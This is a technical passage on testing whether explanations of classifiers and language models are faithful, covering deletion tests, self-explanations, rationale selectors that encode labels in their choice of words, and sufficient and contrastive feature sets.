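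Researchers can also make the altered text less strange without retraining. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding words. One fills the gaps with a language model's guesses, but it was more than ten times slower than the others. In most of their tests they made the network's attention skip the hidden words, which leaves the other words in their original positions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a softer approach by Zhao and Aletras, who perturb the numerical representations of words. The thesis also found that highlights with high faithfulness scores are not necessarily good indicators of how a model uses the context it receives.

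### Asking a language model which words mattered

A language model can classify a text and then list words as the basis for its answer. This takes very little extra computation, whereas LIME may need to run the model hundreds of times. But the list is generated text, and the model may have produced it without any record of how it reached the label.

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tested this with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. They asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an importance score for each word. They had no access to the model's actual probabilities, so they calculated the ERASER scores from ChatGPT's stated confidence. When ChatGPT gave the label first, its word scores did about as well as LIME's. Comprehensiveness was 0.27 for both, and sufficiency was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.20 for LIME.

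These results are weak evidence that the explanations were good, because the methods got similar scores while choosing quite different words. The written confidence was also too coarse to show the effect of removing one word. Removing the word ChatGPT scored highest changed the label in only 7% of sentences. When ChatGPT instead named up to a fifth of the words as most important, removing them all changed the label in 31%.

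Asking ChatGPT for an explanation also affected its predictions. It was 92% accurate when it gave only a label and a confidence, 88% when it added word scores afterwards, and 85% when it gave them first. Huang and colleagues therefore treated each prompt as a separate classifier. An explanation obtained with one prompt may not apply to labels obtained with another.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a test that needs no confidence scores. They asked the model to list the words it needed to determine the sentiment, and replaced those words with a redaction marker. They then asked for the label again, allowing the answer "unknown", in a new session so that the earlier conversation could not influence the result. The explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text.

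The results depended on the model and the task. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, did well on two of the four tasks but not on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral did far better than all the other models.

Madsen and colleagues also replied to the objection about unfamiliar text. In a second version of the test, the model wrote the redacted text itself, and the results were similar. They argue that text produced by the model cannot be unfamiliar to it, so redaction causes no problem in either version. But both versions contain the same markers, and if these distorted the model's answers, they would probably do so in both, so similar results don't rule out distortion.

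In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) give a clearer idea of what a good score would be. They asked two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, to name the most important word in a text, then redacted that word and classified the text again. They also trained the models to name the word whose redaction most lowered the predicted label's probability, which they found by redacting each word in turn. The table shows how often redacting the named word changed the label.

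| Task | 7 billion parameters: before | After training | 13 billion parameters: before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Sentence pairs | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| News topics | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

All of these figures are below 50%, but they should be judged against the highest rate that redacting a single word can achieve, rather than against 100%. On a sample of tweets, redacting the most influential word changed the label in only 34.2% of cases for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one. If the only possible labels are positive and negative, no other single word could do better, because a label changes only when its probability falls below one half. So in most tweets, no single word decides the label. The training closed most of the gap to these ceilings on tweets. Training the models on the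 correct labels instead brought little or no improvement on most tasks.

Doi and colleagues used a redaction test both to choose the training words and to score the results. Their models learned to predict the outcome of that test. This is useful, but it does not show that the models can report how they process an ordinary text.

Another option is to ask the model to edit the text so that its own label changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each doubling of model size was associated with an increase of 12 percentage points in the success rate. These models date from 2024, so the much stronger models of late 2026 may do considerably better. An edit can add new words, so a model that succeeds on this test may still be unable to name the words that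 decided its original answer.

In one version, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits stayed closer to the original and more often matched the evidence that people had marked, but they changed the label less often. The extra step made the explanations more convincing but less accurate about the models' behaviour.

The wording of the prompt can also change the reasons a model gives. *LEX-EC* (2026) examined language models that infer personality from a person's writing. Under a basic prompt, 50.0% of the explanations cited linguistic evidence, and the share rose to 67.7% when the prompt asked for such evidence. The effect on predictions varied by model and did not consistently favour either prompt.

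Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that deletion tests are unsuitable for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change a label. Models sometimes refuse to classify damaged text. They may also keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed, perhaps by relying on prior knowledge.

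Some of these problems have practical solutions. Repeating each test shows how often the label changes by chance. Redacting the same number of random words, as in the ERASER baseline, shows how much of the effect comes from damaging the text. This baseline is especially important when "unknown" is an allowed answer, because a model that answered "unknown" whenever it saw several redaction markers would pass the test no matter which words it had named.

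Guessing from background knowledge is harder to deal with. If a model still labels a review positive after "superb" is redacted, the word may not have mattered in the original. Or it may have decided the original label, and the model guessed only when the word was missing. We can't tell which from the label alone.

All of these tests alter the text, so they provide little evidence about the containment reading. To check that reading, a researcher could collect other reviews that contain the words the model named, have the model classify them, and calculate the share that get the same label as the original review. This share estimates sufficiency in the sense of Dasgupta and colleagues.

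## Can a model hide its decision in the choice of highlighted words?

Deletion tests alter a text to check whether the highlighted words mattered to a classifier that read all of it. Another approach is to build the classifier from two networks. The selector picks the words to highlight, and the predictor computes the label from those words alone.

### Training the two networks

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair on beer reviews, using the reviewers' ratings but no highlights made by people. Their selector gives each word a probability of selection, and a random draw turns these probabilities into a mask $z$, where $z_t$ is 1 if word $t$ is selected and 0 otherwise. Write $x_z$ for the selected words and their positions, $g(x_z)$ for the predictor's output and $y$ for the true rating. The cost of a mask is

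$$\|g(x_z) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second counts the selected words, which favours short highlights. The third counts the places where a selected passage starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. In "The photography is superb and the ending is not bad either", the penalty for highlighting "not bad" is $2\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, and for highlighting "superb" and "bad" it is $2\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$.

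Training minimizes the average cost over the selector's random masks. The beer reviews averaged 145 words, which allows more than $10^{43}$ masks, so nobody can compute this average exactly. Lei and colleagues instead estimated its gradient from a few sampled masks, using the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big],$$

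where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. Each training step makes cheap masks more likely relative to expensive ones. But the cost is a single number for a whole mask and doesn't show which word helped, so estimates from a few masks vary a lot.

The method still worked well on the beer reviews. When it predicted the rating for appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model based on attention weights.

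Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid sampling by training the networks separately. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. Train a network on whole texts and use it to score each word, for example by its attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the words with the highest scores, or the unbroken passage with the highest total.
3. Train a new network on the kept words only.

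The scores don't have to be faithful to the first network, because the highlight is meant to explain only the last one.

### What the guarantee covers

Both methods guarantee that the label $f(x) = g(x_z)$ depends only on the selection. Two texts with the same selected words in the same positions always get the same label, so these highlights have a consistency of 1. However, the selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still change the label by changing which words the selector picks.

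Suppose every review in a dataset contains both commas and full stops. The selector has learned to recognize sentiment and correctly classifies 92% of both positive and negative reviews. It highlights a single comma when it classifies a review as positive and a single full stop when it classifies one as negative. The predictor learns this code, so it is also 92% accurate. The comma determines the predictor's output, but it doesn't explain why the review was classified as positive.

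Training can lead to such a code because the loss favors accurate predictions and short highlights, and a comma counts the same as "superb" toward a highlight's length. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) described the comma code and called this kind of failure degeneration. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), Liu, Niu and colleagues show a trained model that selected only "." from a positive beer review, though they say they cherry-picked the example.

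We can detect the code by measuring sufficiency, but not by measuring consistency. Every review contains a comma, so the sufficiency of "contains a comma, therefore positive" is the share of reviews labelled positive, which is 50%.

FRESH does not reward its selector for sending a code, since the word scores are fixed before the last network starts training. But that network can still learn from any link between the label and the pattern of selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such links by training another network to guess a model's label from the mask alone, without the words. On film reviews with two labels, it was right 69% of the time for the method of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH. On news articles with four topics, the figures were 41% and 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. These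 results show that the masks contain information about the label, but not that the predictors use it. The masks might differ because real evidence for different topics appears in different parts of an article.

### What readers take the highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg use this review to describe a failure that is harder to notice than a lone highlighted comma: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and classifies this one as negative for that reason. It then selects "disappointed" because the predictor will also label that word negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive, but a reader who sees only the highlight would think "disappointed" caused the negative label.

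Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people interpret highlights either as a summary, chosen before any decision and containing everything that influenced it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. Select-then-predict models don't guarantee that either interpretation is correct, because the selector may already have determined the label.

Their remedy, "predict-select-verify", reverses the order of selection and prediction. The predictor first labels the whole text, and the selector then looks for words that get the same label when the predictor sees only those words. The highlight is then evidence for a decision already made, so the selector can't influence the label. This order also avoids the loss of accuracy that often occurs in select-then-predict models. On one set of film reviews, for example, the method of Lei and colleagues made 22% more errors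 than a similar network that read the full text.

The original guarantee no longer holds, since the label now depends on the whole text. The verification step is also weak. A predictor with two labels must assign one of them even to a lone comma. If it labels the comma "positive", the comma passes verification for every positive review. Jacovi and Goldberg recognize that many highlights can pass and that the selector needs another way to find meaningful ones. They suggest highlights that show why the model chose one label over a particular alternative.

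### Detecting a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, a selector trained jointly with its predictor can convey the label by selecting a single feature, using a different one for each label. They observed this with L2X, an earlier joint method, on images of handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel out of 784, and its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy.

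To detect such codes, they developed EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict labels from inputs with a random half of the features hidden. It never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn the code. They trained the predictor in their own explanation method, REAL-X, the same way. The table shows how accurately each method's own predictor and EVAL-X identified digits from the selected pixels. INVASE is another joint method.

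| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The methods selected different numbers of pixels, so the right-hand column does not rank them fairly. Any single pixel would give EVAL-X little information. But the gap for L2X shows that its predictor's accuracy came from the pixel's position, not its brightness. In a separate test, two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

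Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of such codes. Let $v$ be a set of selected positions and $a$ the values found there. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$\Pr(y \mid x_v = a,\ \text{the selector chose } v) \ne \Pr(y \mid x_v = a).$$

The selector's choice of these features is stronger evidence about the label than their presence in the input. For the comma, the probability that the model's label is positive is 100% given that the selector chose it, and 50% given only that the input contains it.

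When $y$ is the model's label, these two probabilities correspond to consistency and sufficiency. If we ignore the word's position, the earlier highlighter that marked "superb" also encodes slightly, because its consistency for a positive review was 98.3% but its sufficiency was only 95%. So encoding is a matter of degree and doesn't require an arbitrary code.

A selector can also encode by leaving out a feature that determines which other features matter. In one of Puli and colleagues' examples, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 1, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 0. The selector shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never shows $c$. Someone who knows only the value of $a$ can predict the label with 70% accuracy. Someone who also knows that the selector chose $a$ can work out that $c$ is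 1 and predict the label with 90% accuracy.

EVAL-X wrongly ranks this selector above one that always shows $c$ and so hides nothing. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X gives to the correct label. This selector scores $0.9\ln 0.7 + 0.1\ln 0.3 = -0.44$, and the one that always shows $c$ scores $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but this is little help when a limit on length makes that score unattainable, as it does here.

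Their score, STRIPE-X, therefore subtracts a penalty, which is a multiple of the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the selected values. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example it is 0.10, and with their multiplier of 20 the selector's score falls to −2.48. Explanations that do not encode have no penalty. With two equally likely labels they never score below −0.69, so a lower score means the explanation encodes. REAL-X failed this test. In a simulation similar to this example, where it could select only one feature, it left out the controlling feature for at least 80% of inputs.

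Puli and colleagues also tested Llama 3, which had to classify short texts such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In other texts, the last sentence was an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model to list every word it had used. For over 70% of the texts, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the last sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

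STRIPE-X relies on estimated probabilities, and the multiplier magnifies any error in the penalty. EVAL-X can also be deliberately manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that EVAL-X predicted the label with 83.7% accuracy from ten-word highlights of film reviews, where the highlights were designed to encode the label. This accuracy was high enough that the highlights were not flagged as encoding. Methods that use the correct label to choose features have a related problem. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that such features can predict the label better than the whole input does. In a mixed review, for instance, the method can leave out every word that counts against the correct label.

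### Testing the words left out

One way to discourage codes during training is to check the words the selector leaves out. If it picks only a comma from a glowing review, words like "superb" are left unselected. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network trained to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is penalized unless this network's error exceeds the main predictor's by a set margin.

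The paper tests this with the selector of Lei and colleagues and with a "label-aware" selector, which first predicts the label from the whole text and then uses that prediction to choose words. The table shows accuracy on sentences about the appearance of beer, where highlights averaged eight words.

| Selector | From the highlight | From the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
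| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues, with third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-aware | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-aware, with third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The label-aware selector's highlights gave the best predictions, yet the words it didn't highlight held more information than those left by a random choice. We would expect this if the selector were encoding its decision in its choice of words. Adding the third network affected this selector much more than the other. On full beer reviews, it raised the share of the label-aware selector's words that people had also marked from 68% to 86%.

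The remaining words still predicted the label 73.6% of the time, well above chance, though an eight-word highlight may be too short to include all the evidence. The method also misses some kinds of encoding. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, hiding $a$ when $c$ is 1 leaves only $b$ and $c$, and neither predicts the label in that case. The third network fails, which is the goal of the training, but the highlight still doesn't show the role of $c$.

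### An adversary that selects words too

Another countermeasure relies on the fact that negative reviews also contain commas. Liu and colleagues train an attacker, a second selector that searches each review for words that will make the predictor give the wrong label. They then train the predictor to give each label a probability of 50% when given the attacker's words.

Suppose that the selector picks the comma from every positive review and the attacker picks it from every negative one. The training target is 100% positive for the selector's commas and 50% for the attacker's, which make up half of the total, so the predictor learns to output 75%. Suppose also that "superb" appears in 190 positive reviews and ten negative ones, and that both networks pick it whenever they can. For "superb", the predictor learns to output $(190 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5)/200$, or 97.5%. The comma still points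 to the right label, but "superb" gives a lower loss, so training favors selecting it.

Liu and colleagues compared the selector's highlights with those that people had marked, in 12 tests on beer and hotel reviews. Adding the attacker to the method of Lei and colleagues raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.9 to 13.6 points in all 12 tests, but they ran each test with only one random seed. Agreement with people is also an indirect measure, because a selector can choose the same words as people and still hide its reasons. The attacker's success rate is more direct evidence. It was very high against ordinary predictors and fell to around 50% after the new training. Some of the successes before that training may have come from genuine criticism in mixed reviews rather than from codes.

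Their other evidence is weaker. A predictor trained on random 10% selections from beer reviews reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while one trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But it did not generalize well to new reviews, so it may have memorized the training fragments. The second predictor may have scored poorly because it had never trained on fragments.

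Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, use an adversary to prove how informative the selected features are. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a type of interactive proof. Arthur is the classifier, Merlin selects features to lead it to the correct class, and Morgana, the adversary, selects features to lead it to a wrong one. Arthur receives no information about which selector supplied the features, and it can output "Don't know".

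Let $\epsilon_c$ be the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to give the correct class with Merlin's features, and $\epsilon_s$ the share for which Morgana gets it to give the wrong class, each measured in the class where it is higher. Precision here is the average chance that an input containing one of Merlin's selections has the same true class as the input it came from. If the classes are equally common,

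$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + k\,\epsilon_s}.$$

The factor $k$ is $\kappa/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures how successful Morgana is relative to Merlin at finding the features that Merlin uses, and $\kappa$ describes how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. With $k = 1$ and both error rates at 5%, precision is at least 90%. With the comma code, Merlin could always succeed, but Morgana could too, by picking commas from negative reviews. The error rates would then be $\epsilon_c = 0$ and $\epsilon_s = 1$, which give a lower bound of 50%, the comma's actual precision. Arthur could guard against Morgana by answering "Don't know" to commas, but then Merlin could no longer use the code.

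A large $\kappa$ weakens the bound. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of fish and fruit, but the same problem can arise with reviews. Suppose six positive reviews each name a different actor, and a seventh names six directors. Six negative reviews each name a different one of those directors, and a seventh names all six actors. If Merlin uses actors to indicate positive reviews and directors to indicate negative ones, it succeeds on 12 of the 14 reviews, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two. Yet each name appears in one positive and one negative review, so its precision is 50%. Here $\kappa$ is 6, and the bound falls to 36%. Nobody can yet confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a network that tests the unselected features would have trouble with the same example.

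On handwritten digits, their bound always stayed below the measured precision when they assumed that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ were harmless. The bound was close for large selections but loose for small ones. They also used census records to test whether Merlin could hide discrimination. They trained the system to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show one feature, and penalized it for showing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still discriminate. With Morgana, Merlin showed sex again. When they increased the penalty, Merlin stopped showing sex, but accuracy fell to 45% and the discrimination ended.

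The records used for this test omitted marital status and relationship. When those features are included, Merlin can convey a person's sex without a code, because nearly every "husband" is a man. Such a feature has high precision and gives Morgana little to exploit, so the adversary does not prevent Merlin from using it.

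## Do sufficient features show what the network relies on?

A rule can be true of every input in its region and still leave out much of what the network uses. Suppose a network labels a review positive if it contains "superb" or "wonderful", and negative otherwise. The rule "contains *superb*, therefore positive" has no exceptions, and the same is true of the rule for "wonderful". Either rule could explain the label of a review with both words, but a reader who sees only one would not know that the other word is also enough.

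The number of such rules can grow quickly. If the network instead requires any five of ten words of praise, a review with all ten has 252 smallest sufficient reasons, one for each choice of five words, and each word appears in half of them.

### Necessity and contrastive reasons

A feature is necessary for a prediction if changing that feature alone can change the label. In the review with both "superb" and "wonderful", neither word is necessary. Bassan and colleagues define a more general concept, the contrastive reason. This is a set $S$ of features that can change the label while all the others keep their values:

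$$f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \ne f(x) \quad \text{for some } z \in \mathcal{X}.$$

For the review with both words, the pair is the only subset-minimal contrastive reason. If the network required both words for a positive label, the pair would be the sufficient reason and each word alone would be a contrastive reason.

A set of features is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not a sufficient reason. Every sufficient reason therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If they shared none, changing the contrastive features could change the label while the sufficient features stayed fixed, which sufficiency rules out. It also follows that a feature is necessary exactly when it belongs to every sufficient reason.

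The three-input network used earlier to illustrate proofs shows why both kinds of reason are useful. It labels the input (0.3, 0.1, 1) negative, and the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$. Raising $x_2$ alone does not make the label positive, though the rule "$x_2$ is 0.1, therefore negative" might suggest that it would. Even with $x_2$ at 1, the score is only 0.05, below the threshold of 0.2. The subset-minimal contrastive reasons are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, so $x_2$ has to change together with one of the other features.

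Bassan and colleagues note that finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard for neural networks but takes polynomial time for decision trees. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is probably harder for both kinds of model.

### Questions cut down to one or two words

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small set of features that is enough for a prediction contains what a person would consider important. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least to the network's confidence, and stops when any further deletion would change the prediction. They also used beam search to look for the shortest reduced input that keeps the prediction.

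They applied the method to three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and deciding how two sentences are related (SNLI). They shortened the question or, for SNLI, the second sentence, and left the rest of the input intact. On average, 2.3 words of each question and 1.5 words of each second sentence remained. The networks' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI, and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did". The network gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

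For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples that the network had answered correctly. One group saw the full text and another saw the fragments. The last column of the table shows people's accuracy on fragments from networks given the extra training described below.

| Task | Full text | Fragment | Fragment after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
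| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

The networks gave the same answers to the fragments as to the full texts, so they were right every time. People did much worse, and in most tests they showed little or no preference for these fragments over random ones of the same length. Feng and colleagues conclude that the fragments don't contain enough information to support any label. That is a little too strong for SNLI, where people averaged 47% over the three labels, compared with 33% for random guessing.

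In one SQuAD example, a paragraph reported that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the first word the method deleted was "Broncos". Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, but the network still answered "Stanford University" with almost the same confidence. The network may still use team names, because it might have answered differently if "Panthers" had replaced "Broncos", and deletion doesn't test that.

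The extra training taught the networks to be uncertain about fragments and hardly changed their accuracy on ordinary inputs. The average SQuAD fragment grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. For one question, the fragment went from "Did" to "spend Astor money on ?".

### A twentieth of the pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with images, using three types of convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The method removes pixels one at a time, replacing each with the average value, to find a minimal set that keeps the network's confidence above a threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the average set contained less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels.

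They also kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every test image. The networks were slightly more confident on these masked images than on the full ones. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the masked images were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the full images.

Such confidence could be a quirk of how networks respond to strange inputs. Carter and colleagues tested whether the dots contain real evidence by training new networks on the dots alone. The table shows accuracy on test images.

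| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

In the third row, the choice of pixels could encode the label, as a selector can when it highlights a comma. The original network selected those pixels after processing the whole image, including in the test set, and the selection was made to support its own prediction. The row therefore may not show that 5% of the pixels contain almost all the evidence in an image. The last row is safer evidence, because a random choice of pixels can't encode the label. Accuracy there is about 50%, five times the chance level, so even a few random pixels contain information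 about the class.

On ImageNet, a larger dataset of photographs, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the edges of the picture and outside the object. In a picture of a traffic light, for example, they were in the sky.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer and larger image classifiers can also give the same label from few pixels. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched for small sufficient sets of pixels for 15 models, requiring only that the label stay the same. The average set covered about 25% of the image for Inception-ResNet V2 and 5.4% for EVA Giant, which has a billion parameters. The sets for different models overlapped little, and one image can contain several sufficient sets with no pixels in common.

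Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones. Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images had larger sets, by 2.6% of the image on average. Both results may be right because the two studies define a sufficient set differently, but the size of the set is not a reliable sign of an error.

Sufficient pixels can look meaningful. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) replaced the other pixels with a mixture of blurred and distorted versions of the same image, and required the result to hold under small shifts and rotations. Their method found compact areas that mostly matched recognizable objects. When they kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from the surroundings, two transformers still gave the original class average probabilities of 74% and 76%. The dots that Carter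 and colleagues found may therefore look strange partly because of the search method they used.

Language models can also do without much of their input. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that, on average, 65% of a prompt containing worked examples could be removed without changing the meaning of the output. The share was higher for larger models, reaching 87% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. This may simply mean that large models need fewer examples.

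Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models multiple-choice tests with the questions removed. All 12 did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right. The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes picked an answer merely because it looked different from the others, but often worked out what the question must have been. When they tried this on the science questions, their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where they answered correctly and 9% of the cases where they did not. Written reasoning is only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but the result shows that a model can succeed on a fragment of the input through sensible inference.

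Other cases look more like defects. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six questions about pictures that three vision-language models all got wrong with over 99% confidence. The models' answers did not change when the relevant part of the picture was removed. These examples were selected, so they do not show how common the problem is.

### Poor explanations or real defects?

One view is that a meaningless fragment is a poor explanation because it shows how the network behaves on strange inputs, not how it classifies ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues compare their fragments to "rubbish examples", inputs that belong to no class but still get a confident label. The extra training supports this view, since it greatly changed how the networks treated fragments but had little effect on their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

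When Carter and colleagues took the pixels selected by one ResNet18 and showed them to another that differed only in its random starting weights, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. Both networks had learned from the same photographs, so their responses to these pixels must depend partly on chance in training. Responses to text fragments seem to depend less on chance. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 SNLI fragments to a network with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. SNLI's second sentences are known to contain clues to the label, and both networks may have learned them.

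Carter and colleagues take the opposite view, that if a network can base its decisions on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation should show them. A method biased toward sensible-looking features would hide the problem. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that used rulers in photographs as evidence, because doctors tend to measure the marks they already suspect. An explanation that highlighted the ruler would be very useful, even though a ruler is a bad medical reason for a diagnosis.

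Their attempts to fix the problem give this view some support. Randomly hiding 20% of the pixels during training and testing made the sufficient sets larger and raised ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%, though its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 points. However, hiding pixels could have enlarged the sets and improved accuracy on corrupted images independently, so this doesn't prove that reliance on small fragments caused the errors on those images.

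Both views are partly right. If a network is highly confident about a fragment that contains little evidence, that is a fault developers should want to know about. But the fragment may not have decided the label of the full image, just as "superb" doesn't decide the label when "wonderful" is also present. A better test would be to alter only the fragment's pixels in the full image and see whether the label changes. Even if it doesn't, the network may have used those pixels along with others that were enough by themselves to produce the label.

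### One function, two networks

Even a complete list of sufficient and contrastive reasons would not reveal the network's internal process. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a review contains "superb" and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ do the same for "wonderful". Here are two networks that each have two hidden units:

$$s_{\text{superb first}} = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$s_{\text{wonderful first}} = \text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

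Both scores equal the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both networks label a review positive if the score is above 0.5. In each network, one unit responds to "superb" and the other to "wonderful". The table shows their outputs.

| Words in the review | Superb-first network: "superb" unit, "wonderful" unit | Wonderful-first network: "superb" unit, "wonderful" unit | Score of both |
|---|---|---|---|
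| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| "Superb" only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "Wonderful" only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

When both words are present, the whole score comes from "superb" in one network and from "wonderful" in the other. Deleting a word from the review doesn't reveal this difference. If we delete "superb", the "wonderful" unit in the superb-first network switches on and the score remains 1. We have to intervene inside the network to see the difference. With both words present, forcing the "superb" unit to zero changes the superb-first network's label to negative but has no effect on the other network.

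The image experiments are weaker evidence of different processes. Trędowicz and colleagues compared a transformer with a convolutional network and found that the pixels sufficient for each had an average overlap of 0.13, measured as shared pixels divided by all the pixels in either set. Repeated searches on the same network gave overlaps of about 0.6, so random variation in the search does not explain the low overlap. But the two networks respond differently to masked images, so they have different decision functions, and that alone can make their sufficient sets differ.

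### A region that is both sufficient and necessary

One way to avoid hiding an alternative reason is to require that the label rarely occurs outside the region. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region $R$ of inputs and a range $T$ of outputs, such as probabilities above 0.8, that give a high value of

$$\Pr\big(f(x') \in T \mid x' \in R\big) \cdot \Pr\big(f(x') \notin T \mid x' \notin R\big),$$

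where $f$ is the network's numerical output. The first factor measures sufficiency and the second necessity. This is necessity of a region, which is different from the necessity of a single feature. For the network that accepts either word, the region "contains *superb*" would lose points for every review that contains only "wonderful". The region "contains at least one of the two" would score 1.

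In the running example of 10,000 reviews, the region "contains *superb*" has a sufficiency of 95%. The classifier labels 4,990 of the 9,800 reviews outside the region negative, so the region's necessity is 50.9%. The product of sufficiency and necessity is 48%.

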